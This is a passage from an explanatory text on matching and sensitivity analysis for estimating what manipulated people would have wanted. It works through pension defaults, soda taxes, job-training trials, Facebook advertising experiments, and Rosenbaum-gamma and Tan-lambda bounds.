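This model quantifies the effort account of resistance described earlier. It is deliberately extreme, because it attributes all the remaining variation in who follows the default to differences in what is at stake. If employees with the same recorded traits differed greatly in how much effort the decision took, for reasons unrelated to their preferences, the result would move back towards the matched estimate.

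Employees may also misjudge what is at stake. In their *Online Appendix* (2018), Goldin and Reck consider people who have to look into a plan before they know whether it suits them. A woman might have a lot to gain from the plan but wrongly expect to be better off without it. Under the opt-in rule, she doesn't look into it. Under the opt-out rule, she looks into leaving, discovers that the plan is good for her, and stays. She would appear to be a default-follower with no strong view, even though she had a lot to gain. To infer her preference from the choices of consistent employees, a researcher would also have to know something about her beliefs.

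The estimates differ as follows:

| Assumption about default-followers | Default-followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| No keener than consistent employees | 0% to 77.7% | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Same as consistent employees with the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
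| Least at stake, within each group | 56.1% | 69.2% |

All these figures come from the same employees and the same enrolment rates. The matched estimate has a standard error of only 1.2 points, so sampling error alone would put it between about 68.5% and 73.3%. The 56.1% estimate is well below that range, though it is less precise, with a standard error of 4.7 points. Data on ten times as many employees would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't show which assumption is right.

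The figures in the last column are closer together because the consistent employees, whose preferences Goldin and Reck think they know, make up 63% of the workforce. We can fairly safely conclude that most employees prefer to be in the plan. This doesn't help a researcher who wants to know the uninfluenced values of captured people, since everyone in that group was susceptible.

One way to avoid matching is to observe a random sample of people in a setting without the bias. Goldin imagines a sandwich shop that gives each customer an apple or an orange. When the oranges are more prominent, 82.5% of customers take one, and when the apples are more prominent, 52.5% still take an orange. When both are equally prominent, 60% do. If that last figure reflects what customers really want, the share of the easily swayed customers who prefer oranges is

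(60 − 52.5) / (82.5 − 52.5) = 25%.

Most customers prefer oranges, but most of those whose choice depends on the display prefer apples. The method is sensitive to errors in the overall figure, though. If 70% of all customers really preferred oranges, 58% of the swayed customers would prefer them. Swayed customers are only 30% of the total, so a ten-point error about all customers becomes a 33-point error about them.

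For the pension plan, Goldin suggests that an employer could give a random sample of employees a financial counsellor and see what they chose. To choose between the last two rows of the table, the employer would have to distinguish 75% from 69% among the counselled employees, and be sure that the counsellor had not persuaded anyone. Goldin and Reck also propose experiments that vary how easily people are swayed, for example by putting some under time pressure.

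### What a soda drinker with a dietitian's knowledge would buy

Employees who went against the default showed that they were consistent, so Goldin and Reck did not have to decide in advance who was unbiased. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, start by defining an unbiased consumer as someone who knows as much about nutrition as a dietitian and has full self-control. They wanted to know how many sugary drinks American households would buy if they met that definition, so that a tax could correct for the excess.

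Allcott and colleagues surveyed 18,000 households that were already recording their grocery purchases for the market research company Nielsen. They measured nutrition knowledge with a quiz and used the average score of the 24 dietitians and nutritionists among the respondents, 0.92, as the standard for the unbiased consumer. To measure self-control, they asked respondents how well they were described by a statement that they drank sugary drinks "more often than I should", and counted "not at all" as full self-control. Households in the bottom tenth for nutrition knowledge bought more than twice as many sugary drinks as those in the top tenth.

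That gap could exist because people who know little about nutrition also like soda more. The survey therefore asked how much people enjoyed various drinks and how important it was to them to stay healthy. Allcott and colleagues then fitted a regression of the form

ln(purchases + 1) = τ · b + effects of tastes, income and other traits + error,

where b stands for the scores for knowledge and self-control, and τ is the change in log purchases that goes with a higher score. The other traits included education, age, race, household size, work and county. If b* is the unbiased consumer's score, a household's predicted unbiased purchases are given by

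ln(unbiased purchases) = ln(actual purchases) + τ · (b* − b).

Allcott and colleagues take only the knowledge score from dietitians, which is more careful than assuming that everybody should shop like them. People who become dietitians probably care more than most about their diet, so their purchases would be a poor guide to what others want. The prediction starts with what each household actually buys, so a family that loves cola is still predicted to buy a lot of it.

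They estimate that the average household would buy 31% fewer sugary drinks if it were unbiased, or 37% fewer when they use people's own reports of what they drink instead of purchase records. The estimated reduction is larger for poorer households, at 37% to 48% for those with incomes below $10,000 and 27% to 32% for those above $100,000. In their main calculation, the best nationwide tax is 1.42 cents per ounce. They estimate that this tax would make Americans better off by about $2.4 billion a year, and that about $1 billion of that gain would be lost if the government ignored consumers' biases when setting the tax.

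The result depends on τ being the effect of bias alone. For that, among households with the same measured tastes and other traits, those with more knowledge and self-control must not also differ in how much soda they would want if unbiased. Allcott and colleagues call this assumption "the key weakness of our approach". Their questions about taste are noisy and incomplete, and someone who has never much liked sweet drinks may find it easier to take an interest in nutrition. Suppose that a third of τ reflected hidden tastes of this kind. The 31% would then fall to roughly

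1 − 0.69^(2/3) = 22%.

As a partial check, they left out some of the traits to see how much τ changed. The apparent effect of bias grew when they left out the measures of taste, income and education, but changed little when they left out the other demographic traits or the county. They take the second result as a sign that unmeasured traits may not matter much either, but warn that this is far from conclusive, since the measured traits explain only a small part of the variation in purchases.

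The check seems less reassuring than that, because an unmeasured liking for sweet drinks would presumably behave more like the measured tastes than like household size. Removing the measured tastes, together with income and education, did change the estimate. Most studies of shopping don't ask about tastes, so it is good that Allcott and colleagues did. But if a few survey questions capture only part of what people like, some of the remaining difference in purchases is probably still due to taste.

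People's answers to the self-control question depend partly on their consumption, which the answers are supposed to explain. Someone who hardly ever drinks soda can't easily say that he drinks it more often than he should, however weak his will. Allcott and colleagues also worry that "should" may mean different things to different people. A man may think he ought to drink less in an ideal world and still be making a sensible choice in this one. They tried leaving self-control out, halving or doubling its effect, and using answers from two adults in the same household to correct for random errors. The correction made self-control look more important. None of these steps would remove an error caused by heavy soda drinkers being more likely to admit to drinking too much.

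The 31% estimate could also be too low. Allcott and colleagues measured only two biases, and if people also pay too little attention to the harm soda does, the true excess is larger.

Experiments that teach people about nutrition are another way to estimate the effect of knowledge, but they can show what people would buy without bias only if the lessons remove the whole bias. According to Allcott and colleagues, a review of such experiments found limited effects. This could mean either that ignorance has little to do with how much soda people buy, or that the lessons were incomplete and people forgot them.

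### Pharmacists and headache pills

Expert shoppers seem to make a better comparison group when the choice depends less on taste. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues (2015) found that doctors and pharmacists were more likely than other people to buy generic medicines instead of branded ones. They inferred that other shoppers were mistaken to pay for the brand.

Few people strongly prefer one brand of painkiller, so it is easier to believe that a pharmacist and a teacher want the same thing from a headache pill than from a soft drink. Allcott and colleagues point out that the comparison still needs the assumption about hidden tastes. If the generic pill is a perfect substitute for the branded one, anybody who pays more for the brand is making a mistake, and there is no need to look at what pharmacists buy. Pharmacists' choices are useful only if the two pills might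 differ in some way that matters, such as the coating or the packaging, and pharmacists and teachers might then care about that difference to different degrees.

That seems logically right, but it makes the two cases sound more alike than they are. A shopper would have to care a good deal about coatings to justify paying much more for the same drug, but an ordinary difference in taste could explain a large difference in soda purchases. Matching captured people is more like the soda case, because what they would want from their money or friendships varies at least as much as people's taste in drinks.

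### Whether there is a preference to recover

Both methods assume that people swayed by a frame still have preferences worth counting. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a welfare measure in which a person prefers one option to another only if she would choose it in every frame, as Goldin explains in *Libertarian Quasi-Paternalism* (2017). This measure doesn't rank the options for someone who chooses whichever one is the default. Without the assumption that such people have preferences worth counting, the analysis of the pension plan would stop at the 77.7% among consistent employees.

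Considering only the people whose choices were not swayed is sometimes sensible. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum in which the wording of the question sways some voters. Showing each wording to half the electorate would not solve the problem, because the swayed voters would split evenly and pull the result towards 50%. Counting only the people who would vote the same way under either wording may be the best anyone can do.

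For pensions, Goldin replies that if default-followers had no relevant preferences, no default could bring their choices closer to what they want. That is true, but someone who thinks they have no such preferences could accept it. A better reply is that the plan has consequences for a default-follower even if she hasn't thought about them. She loses the employer's contributions if she leaves the firm after a year, but retires with much more money if she stays for thirty. One option can therefore be better for her even if she has never compared the two.

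Default-followers may also get what they want under both rules, because they care more about avoiding the paperwork than about being in the plan. Goldin finds this hard to believe of a major financial decision, and cites research showing that the paperwork would have to be as bad as losing thousands of dollars, on average, to explain what people do. For smaller decisions it may well be true. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, find that the best policy depends on which explanation is right. If people are avoiding a real cost, the employer should choose the default that leaves the fewest people needing to opt out. If they are making a mistake, it may be better to push them into choosing for themselves.

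### How far these cases resemble capture

The same question about selection applies to the young Replika user and the person who follows a default, but a default doesn't change a person's values. An employee hired in March 1998 presumably wanted the same things from her retirement as one hired in May. Goldin and Reck assume this explicitly, and Allcott and colleagues likewise assume that people have an unbiased preference for soda alongside their biased choice. But after twenty years of betting, a gambler may no longer have the values the researcher is trying to estimate.

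The algebra still works if V(0) replaces the fixed preference. In the population of 1,000, 54% of people would endorse saving if uninfluenced, compared with 60% of the resistant four fifths. The sandwich-shop reasoning then gives (54 − 0.8 × 60) / 0.2 = 30% for the susceptible people, which is correct. Data that satisfy the other assumptions are harder to find.

The firm enrolled some employees by default and left others out by default, so Goldin and Reck could identify both those who insisted on joining and those who insisted on staying out. A betting app pushes people only toward betting. A man who has used it and still wants to save his windfall has resisted its influence. If he wants to bet the windfall, the app may have changed his preference, or he may have wanted to bet anyway.

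The date of hire also determined which default each employee faced, whereas people largely choose whether to open a betting app or talk to an AI companion. Monotonicity is less plausible for persuasion than for defaults. Hardly anyone would join a pension plan only because it was not the default, but a crude propaganda video could easily put some viewers off a cause they would otherwise have supported.

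Soda is closer to capture than a default is, since people drink it for years and some wish they drank less. But someone who has drunk soda since childhood may like very sweet drinks because of it. Allcott and colleagues match people on how much they enjoy the taste now, which is reasonable for predicting what they would buy with better knowledge and more self-control. Using that match to estimate what they would want if they had never tasted soda would be the same mistake as matching a gambler on his present love of risk.

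## Matched estimates checked against randomized experiments

Allcott and colleagues could not test their 31% estimate, because nobody has observed the same households shopping with a dietitian's knowledge and full self-control. Matched estimates can be tested against a randomized experiment, because its control group shows how the treated people would have behaved, on average, without the treatment. A researcher can replace that group with matched people from outside the experiment and check whether the estimated effect stays the same.

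Both versions use the same treated people, so their average cancels out of the difference between the two estimates of the effect:

(treated − matched) − (treated − control) = control − matched.

Any disagreement beyond chance is therefore an error in the matched estimate of how the treated people would have turned out without treatment. For captured people, that untreated outcome is V(0). The experiments below measured earnings, purchases and shared links rather than values, but the same reasoning applies.

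### Job training without the control group

The economist Robert LaLonde made this test famous in 1986. The National Supported Work programme had randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects, including former drug addicts and offenders, about half to up to a year of training and the rest to a control group. In the experiment, training raised men's later earnings by $886 a year. LaLonde replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and adjusted for every trait he had data on. His estimates ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466, depending on which survey respondents he used.

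Few of those respondents resembled the trainees. Imbens and Xu report that the trainees earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, before the programme, while the men in the two surveys averaged about $14,000 and $19,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensity scores to compare trainees only with similar men, and kept only the trainees with two years of earlier earnings on record. The experimental effect for this smaller group was $1,794, and the matched estimates came close to it.

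Imbens and Xu reanalysed the smaller group with ten methods. After they dropped people without a counterpart, the methods largely agreed with one another. The estimates also agreed with the experiment when they used one survey, but with the other survey every method showed a loss where the experiment showed a gain of $306. Those estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) repeated the exercise with four methods and confirmed the agreement with the experiment for the first survey, with estimates between about $1,100 and $2,400 against a benchmark of $1,761.

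The good result may have been luck. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test on 1975 earnings, which the training could not have affected, and every method produced an estimate of a large loss with both surveys. The reason may be only that matching requires the 1975 earnings, which the test has to leave out, or the trainees may have differed from their matches in something unmeasured, such as perseverance. Either way, the test does not support unconfoundedness, and a researcher without the experiment would have had no good reason to trust the estimate.

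An estimate can also be correct on average but far off for particular kinds of people. Before Imbens and Xu trimmed the first survey, the estimates based on it for trainees with different traits ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102. In the experiment, they ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. Trimming brought the two sets of estimates closer together.

Checking overlap shows whether the estimate depends heavily on the method, and a placebo test gives some idea of whether the estimate is credible. Imbens and Xu give an example of a study that passes, a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded six years of earnings before the win. A researcher who studies captured people but has no baseline data can check overlap but can't run the most useful kind of placebo test.

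Researchers might test some other trait instead. For the programme's female participants, Imbens and Xu used the number of children they had in 1975, and that test also failed to support unconfoundedness. A gambling researcher could check whether gamblers and their matches had the same marks at primary school. A difference would warn that the groups may not be comparable, but finding none would be weak reassurance, since people with the same marks can want very different things from their money.

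A matched estimate can also disagree with an experiment for reasons other than hidden traits. Eckles and Bakshy (2017) note in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* that some studies comparing the two methods drew their treated and comparison groups from different places or years, or asked them different survey questions. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*. The observational part of the Women's Health Initiative at first suggested that combined hormone therapy protected women from heart disease, but the trial found that it raised the risk. Many of the treated women in the observational part had started the therapy before they enrolled, and those who had heart trouble soon after starting were missing from the treated group.

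Demirel and colleagues propose a way to tell such causes apart. If hidden traits influence who gets treated, the bias should be largest among the kinds of patients whose treatment is hardest to predict from measured traits. If they influence who enters the study, the bias should be largest among those whose entry is hardest to predict. But the method needs a trial to measure the bias.

### Advertisements on Facebook

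Two studies at Facebook avoid many of these complications because everyone in each study used the same platform, which recorded their behaviour in the same way. The first, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), used 663 advertising experiments. In each, Facebook had randomly withheld a campaign's advertisements from part of the intended audience. The researchers set that control group aside and compared users who saw the advertisements with users who were eligible to see them but did not.

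They had more than 5,000 features to adjust for. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) list these in an earlier version of the paper: age, friends, interests, recent activity, Facebook's own estimate of how likely each user was to respond, and up to a month of earlier visits to the advertiser's site or purchases from it. They measured the effect as *lift*,

lift = extra responses caused by the advertisement / responses that would have occurred anyway.

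The median true lift was 28% for early steps such as viewing a page, 19% for middle steps such as putting an item in a basket, and 6% for final steps such as buying. The better of two methods, a doubly robust one using machine learning, had median errors of 115, 107 and 62 percentage points, respectively.

Suppose a campaign has a true lift of 28% and a matched estimate of 143%, which is 115 points too high. If 1,280 people who saw the advertisement viewed the page, the true lift means that 1,000 of them would have done so anyway, while the estimate implies that only 527 would have. The matched users are much less interested in the product than the people who saw the advertisement would have been without it.

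Not every estimate was too high, and adjustment usually helped. In the earlier version, the machine-learning method came closer to the truth than a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed users in about four fifths of cases. Propensity-score matching did worse on average, estimating a median lift of 64% for final steps when the true median was 5%. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) had already found that in half of the 15 Facebook experiments it studied, every method misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of three.

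### Links shared by friends

Eckles and Bakshy studied how seeing a friend share a link on Facebook affects whether a user shares it too. For a small, randomly chosen fraction of user-link pairs, Facebook withheld the friend's post. Users who saw the post shared the link about 1,303 times per million, compared with 192 times per million when it was withheld. Seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

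The researchers then replaced this control group with 677 million cases in which nobody had shown the user the link. A plain comparison gave a ratio of 28.5, which was 320% too high. This is the homophily problem that Shalizi and Thomas described, since people whose friends post articles from a newspaper often read it themselves.

| Traits adjusted for | Estimated shares per million without seeing the post | Estimated ratio |
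|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | 58 | 22.4 |
| Basic traits, including friends and activity on Facebook | 65 | 20.0 |
| Basic traits and earlier sharing from 3,703 other sites | 112 | 11.6 |
| Basic traits and earlier sharing from the same site | 149 | 8.8 |
| All of these | 175 | 7.4 |
| Experiment | 192 | 6.8 |

Most of the reduction in bias came from one covariate, the number of links to the same site that the user had shared in the previous six months (for a *New York Times* article, the number of *Times* links). Adding it to the basic traits reduced the ratio's bias by 91%. Adding earlier sharing from all the other sites reduced the bias by 97%, and the result was then statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

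These percentages overstate how well matching estimates the counterfactual itself. The plain comparison puts unprompted sharing at 46 per million, 146 below the true figure. Adjusting for age and gender closes only 8% of that gap, adding same-site sharing to the basic traits closes about 70%, and the full model closes 88%. The ratio improves faster because the counterfactual is its denominator, so an estimate close to zero greatly inflates it. For a researcher estimating V(0), the middle column of the table is the better measure of the method, and even the best estimate there is 9% too low.

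### Why one study came close and the other did not

Part of the difference is due to scale. Eckles and Bakshy's best estimate of lift is 644% and the true lift is 579%, an error of 65 percentage points, which is about the same as the median error for purchases in the advertising study. The error looks small because friends have a large effect on sharing, whereas most advertisements have a small effect on buying. But the advertising estimates often missed the counterfactual by much more than 9%, so scale isn't the whole explanation.

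The advertising system also used information that the researchers did not have. Facebook chooses which advertisement to show by auction, and an advertiser's chance of winning depends partly on a continually updated prediction of whether the user will respond. Suppose a woman looks at running shoes on a shop's website on Tuesday. The prediction rises, she sees the shop's advertisement on Wednesday, and she buys the shoes on Thursday, as she would have done anyway. The researchers had her general activity as of the Sunday before the campaign and the prediction from the first auction that included her. They did not have the prediction that led to Wednesday's advertisement, because Facebook did not keep it for later analysis.

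Gordon and colleagues call this more of a data problem than a model problem. It would recur with any persuasive system that chooses its targets by predicted response. If a betting firm sends free offers to the customers its software predicts will give in, exposure depends on estimated susceptibility. To find a fair match, an outside researcher would need the estimate the firm had when it sent each offer.

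In the study of shared links, users had to have a friend who had shared the link, and their own sharing over the previous six months was a good guide to the tastes they had in common with that friend, such as liking a particular newspaper. The advertising researchers also had some data on earlier behaviour, so a lack of it can't explain what went wrong. But their data covered a month of visits to one shop, which is probably a poor guide to who is about to buy shoes.

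Adjusting for earlier behaviour reduces bias only if people had a chance to show that behaviour. Eckles and Bakshy divided the sites into five groups by their popularity before the study. For the least popular group, all the observational estimates remained similarly biased, because hardly anyone had shared a link from those sites before. Eckles and Bakshy warn that studies of new or rare behaviour may have the same problem.

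### Thirty-seven trials and the tax records

The largest recent test returns to job training with much better data. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, took 37 randomized trials and predicted what each trial's participants would have earned without the programme. Their predictions came from the tax records of other American adults, which cover 327 million people over 27 years. (Chetty leads an organization that builds on these methods to invest in training programmes.)

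The matched estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the experimental ones. After subtracting chance variation, Chetty and colleagues estimated that bias caused a typical error of $1,717 a year. This is small compared with the standard deviation of the programmes' true effects, which was $5,699. The total error, including chance, was $2,073, slightly below the trials' $2,126, because the matched estimates could use many more people.

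The covariates mattered much as they did at Facebook. With demographic traits alone, the typical bias was $10,603, almost twice the standard deviation of the true effects. With only the place where people had lived, it was $13,021. With only five years of earnings and employment and the industries people had recently worked in, it was $3,822. Adding demographics and place to these reduced it to $1,717.

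A flexible model also reduced the bias, which qualifies the point that better estimators cannot fix a poor comparison. Across the 37 trials, LaLonde's kind of regression left a bias of $4,485. A linear regression with the full set of traits and the larger sample left $2,698, and the machine-learning model removed about $1,000 more. But with only LaLonde's few traits, the same model left $3,279 even in the larger sample, because it could not make up for the lack of a detailed work history.

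Chetty and colleagues reject the hypothesis that their estimates are unbiased in all the trials (p < 0.001), but the estimated bias falls to zero when they leave out the welfare-to-work and subsidized-job trials. They take this as a sign that the method works even better for ordinary training. The result is less reassuring for research on addiction, because people who enter the excluded programs from welfare may have more in common with gamblers in crisis than ordinary trainees do.

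The errors occur mostly in the year participants enrol. Many adults sign up for training because they have just lost a job. Earlier records can't predict the loss, so the matched estimate of what participants would have earned that year is too high. The error largely disappears in the following years because most people who lose a job find another. In a New York trial of computer training, for example, the matched estimate of the effect two to five years later was $8,497, against $8,747 in the experiment.

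People who turn to an AI companion after a bereavement or divorce may follow a similar course. If so, a matched study would overstate the harm in the first months and become more accurate as the shock faded. But grief may last longer than unemployment, and someone who has lost a partner may never return to what their earlier records would predict.

Chetty and colleagues trust their estimate of the error only for programmes that resemble those in the trials and serve similar people with work histories. They cite Bernard and colleagues (2025), who compared matched estimates with trials in developing countries, mostly using small datasets, and found substantial bias.

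### Matching captured people without the best covariate

For a man who has been betting since his teens, a researcher would have age, sex, parents' schooling and childhood address to match on. Matching on traits like these left a bias of more than $10,000 in the training trials and closed less than a tenth of the gap in the study of shared links. In both, matching worked when it used a record of the same kind of behaviour from before the treatment. For a gambler, that would be a record of how he handled money before he bet, which hardly exists for someone who started in his teens.

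The problem is less severe for people who were first influenced later in life. Someone who first used an AI companion at forty may have left twenty years of purchases, messages and posts from before then. Yuan and colleagues matched on one year of such posts. Earlier records can help even if they don't cover the exact behavior being studied. In the table above, accounting for earlier sharing from other sites closed almost half of the gap, even when the researchers left out earlier sharing from the same site.

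Questionnaire answers collected after the manipulation may reflect its influence, and adjusting for answers collected beforehand would still leave some bias. Perrett and Kanopka (2026) show in *Measurement Induced Confounding* that adjusting for a test score, or for the individual answers used to compute it, does not fully remove confounding by a trait such as motivation, because the answers measure the trait with error.

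Suppose future gamblers average 60 on a scale of love of risk, other people average 50, and a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is noise. A researcher pairs a future gambler and a non-gambler who both scored 55. The gambler's score is low for his group, so part of the shortfall is probably noise, and the best guess at his true level is 56. Likewise, the best guess for his match is 54. Matching on the score therefore leaves two points of the original ten-point difference. Perrett and Kanopka recommend modelling the answers on the scale, the treatment and the outcome together, which accounts for the noise if the model is right.

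All these tests concern only the first gate, which is whether a person receives the treatment. A trainee counts as treated whether or not the training helps him, and a Facebook user counts as exposed whether or not the advertisement persuades her. Matches for captured people must also be similarly susceptible, and none of these experiments tested whether matching can achieve that.

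## Bounding the values that matching cannot recover

Researchers who match manipulated people with uninfluenced ones rarely have an experiment to check the result against. They can still do a *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how far hidden bias of an assumed strength could move the estimate. This gives a range that widens as the assumed bias gets stronger.

In the population of 1,000, 60% of resistant people endorse option A, which is to put a windfall into savings. A researcher who uses them as comparators would conclude that most captured people would also have endorsed A if uninfluenced, but the true figure is 30%. The researcher cannot observe that figure, but can calculate how strong the hidden bias would have to be for the true figure to be 50% or less.

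Most sensitivity analyses test how much confounding would make an effect disappear. *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for Balancing Weights* (Soriano, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual summary as the smallest amount of confounding at which the confidence interval for the effect includes zero. In the example, that summary would be very reassuring. Nobody endorses A once captured, so the comparison shows a fall of 60 points, and the true fall could be zero only if none of the captured people would have endorsed A without capture. But the conclusion that most of them would have endorsed A fails if the true share is 50% instead of 60%. Data that strongly support the claim that an influence changed people can therefore be weak evidence about what most of them would have wanted.

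The threshold need not be zero. Soriano and colleagues mention studies that use the smallest effect of practical interest. For a yes-or-no value, 50% is a natural choice.

### Bounds without any assumption

The economist Charles Manski proposed bounds that use only the data and the limits of the scale. The researcher fills in every missing answer with the lowest possible value, then with the highest, and reports both results.

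Suppose the influence has reached all 1,000 people and captured the 200 who are susceptible but not the 800 who are resistant. The share of captured people who would have endorsed A could then be anything from 0% to 100%, as with the default-followers in the pension plan.

The bounds are much narrower for the population as a whole. Dorn and Yap (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*, give the upper bound as

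(share observed × their average) + (share missing × highest possible value).

Here that is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%, and the lower bound is 48%.

Adding more comparators would not narrow the range of 0% to 100% for captured people. If the value has no natural maximum, as with the hours someone would spend on a hobby over a lifetime, the upper bound may not be finite. Narrower bounds require an assumption about how captured people differ from their matches.

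### Assuming a gap

The simplest assumption is the size of the difference itself. Let b be the average uninfluenced value of captured people minus that of their matches. Then

average V(0) of captured people = matched estimate + b.

The estimate falls from 60% to 50% if b is −10 points, and to the true 30% if b is −30 points. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) calls the difference b the *confounding function*, and others call it the bias function.

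Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, reduce the approach to two steps that a reader of a published study can follow without the original data. The reader takes the confidence interval for the effect, after the study's own adjustments, and finds the end closer to zero. For the interval to include zero, the treated group would have had to differ from the comparison group by at least the distance from that end to zero, even without the treatment. Zhang and Small credit the idea to James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Daniel Scharfstein, who formalized it around 1999.

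The same steps work for a level. If the 60% comes from a sample of 400 comparators, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 65%. A gap of 5 points would be enough to bring 50% into the interval, while moving the estimate itself to 50% would take a gap of 10 points.

A researcher can also assume different gaps for different kinds of people. Suppose three quarters of the captured people left school early, and the gap is −12 points for them and −4 for the rest. The average gap is 0.75 × (−12) + 0.25 × (−4) = −10 points, which again removes the majority.

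This method has the advantage that people who know nothing about statistics can argue about its assumption. A clinician may well have a view on whether her patients would have been 10 points less keen on saving than their neighbours if they had never bet. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, object that nobody can try every possible difference between two groups. This objection matters less for the average of a yes-or-no answer, because the difference can only lie between −60 and +40 points.

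A more serious weakness is that assuming a size for the gap comes close to assuming the answer. The calculation doesn't show how a gap might arise or what sort of person would cause it. Zhang and Small warn that the method's ease of use can mislead people about how robust a study is, since a large estimate can look safe even when the study left out the most important traits.

### Limiting the odds of capture with gamma

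In 1987 Paul Rosenbaum proposed a limit on how much hidden traits can affect who receives a treatment. Applied to capture, it compares two people with the same measured traits. If unconfoundedness held, they would have the same odds of capture, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Rosenbaum's gamma is the largest factor by which hidden traits may make those odds differ:

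1/Γ ≤ (odds for one person) / (odds for the other) ≤ Γ.

If gamma (Γ) is 1, hidden traits make no difference to who is captured, so in a matched pair with one captured member, each person is equally likely to be that member. With a larger Γ, the probability for one of them can be as high as Γ / (1 + Γ), which is 60% when Γ is 1.5.

Rosenbaum used gamma to test whether a treatment had any effect. Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors*, use it to bound the average of the outcomes that nobody observed, which is what a researcher needs for V(0). For a yes-or-no value, their method comes down to reweighting the comparators. Of every 100 resistant people, 60 endorse A and 40 do not. In the worst case, people who would reject A have odds of capture Γ times as high as people who would endorse it. Each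 of the 40 then represents Γ times as many captured people as each of the 60, and the lowest possible share of captured people who would have endorsed A is

60 / (60 + 40Γ).

The majority disappears when 60 / (60 + 40Γ) equals one half, which gives 60 = 40Γ and Γ = 1.5. The fraction equals the true 30% when 60 = 0.3 × (60 + 40Γ), which gives 42 = 12Γ and Γ = 3.5.

The counts confirm the second figure. Of the people who would endorse A if uninfluenced, 60 are captured and 480 are not, so their odds of capture are 0.125. Of those who would reject it, 140 are captured and 320 are not, so their odds are 0.4375, which is 3.5 times as high.

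These figures treat the 60% as exact. But with only 400 comparators, the lower end of its confidence interval is about 55%, so a gamma of about 1.23 is enough to bring 50% within the range.

Zhao and colleagues cite a point by Robins that the hidden trait in the definition of gamma can be the missing outcome, which here is V(0). The researcher then only has to limit how much the odds of capture differ between people who would endorse A and people who would not. If the hidden trait were susceptibility itself, gamma would be infinite, because a resistant person has no chance of capture, and the bounds would go back to 0% and 100%.

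When the value is an amount, the bounds also depend on the spread of the comparators' answers. Suppose ten uninfluenced people would bet an average of £10 of a £100 windfall. If nine would bet nothing and one would bet all of it, a gamma of 2 allows an average for captured people of £5.26 to £18.18. If all ten would bet exactly £10, both bounds are £10 for any finite gamma, because reweighting identical answers doesn't change their average.

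That certainty is unwarranted if the captured people would have given an answer that none of their matches gave. A finite gamma rules this out by assumption. That assumption is questionable when all the comparators are resistant, since they may all lack an unusual appetite for betting.

### Comparing each person with the average using lambda

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced a related limit in 2006, known as the *marginal sensitivity model*. Gamma compares two people with each other. Lambda compares a person's true odds of capture with the odds that a researcher would calculate from measured traits alone:

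1/Λ ≤ (odds given measured and hidden traits) / (odds given measured traits) ≤ Λ.

In the example, with no measured traits, the odds of capture are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A lambda of 2 allows a person's true odds to be between 0.125 and 0.5, so someone who appears to have a 20% chance of capture could have a true chance between 11% and 33%.

Let q be the share of captured people who would have endorsed A. By Bayes' rule, the odds of capture for people who would endorse A are q / 0.6 times the average odds, and the odds for people who would reject it are (1 − q) / 0.4 times the average. Both ratios have to lie between 1/Λ and Λ. If lambda is 2, then

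0.5 ≤ q / 0.6 ≤ 2, so q is at least 30%,

0.5 ≤ (1 − q) / 0.4 ≤ 2, so q is between 20% and 80%.

Both conditions hold only if q is between 30% and 80%. The truth is at the very edge of this range.

For the majority to disappear, q has to be 50%. The two ratios are then 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so a lambda of 1.25 is enough. Dividing 1.25 by 0.83 gives 1.5, the gamma found above. Lambda is smaller because the average odds lie between those of the two groups, so each group is closer to the average than to the other group. Zhao and colleagues prove that the lambda needed to cover a given amount of bias is at least the square root of the corresponding gamma and at most gamma itself.

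| Assumed strength | Range if this is gamma | Range if this is lambda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 55% to 65% | 50% to 68% |
| 1.5 | 50% to 69% | 40% to 73% |
| 2 | 43% to 75% | 30% to 80% |
| 3.5 | 30% to 84% | 17% to 89% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

A study that is "robust up to 2" has therefore passed a harder test if the 2 is a lambda. The first and last rows are the extremes of a single scale, as Dorn and Yap show for a wider class of such limits. The scale runs from assuming unconfoundedness, which gives a single number, to assuming nothing, which gives Manski's bounds.

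An estimate can have a high tipping point and still be far from the truth. Using randomly unexposed people as comparators brings the estimate closer to the truth, at 54%, but lowers the gamma at which the majority would disappear from 1.5 to 0.54 / 0.46 = 1.17. The better comparison looks more fragile because its estimate is closer to 50%.

### Bounds that are wider than they need to be

For a lambda of 2, Zhao and colleagues' procedure gives a range of 27% to 86% in the example, wider than the 30% to 80% above. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) explains that the range is wider because it includes some values that cannot fit the data. Bounds are *sharp* if they contain every value that fits both the data and the assumed limit, and no others.

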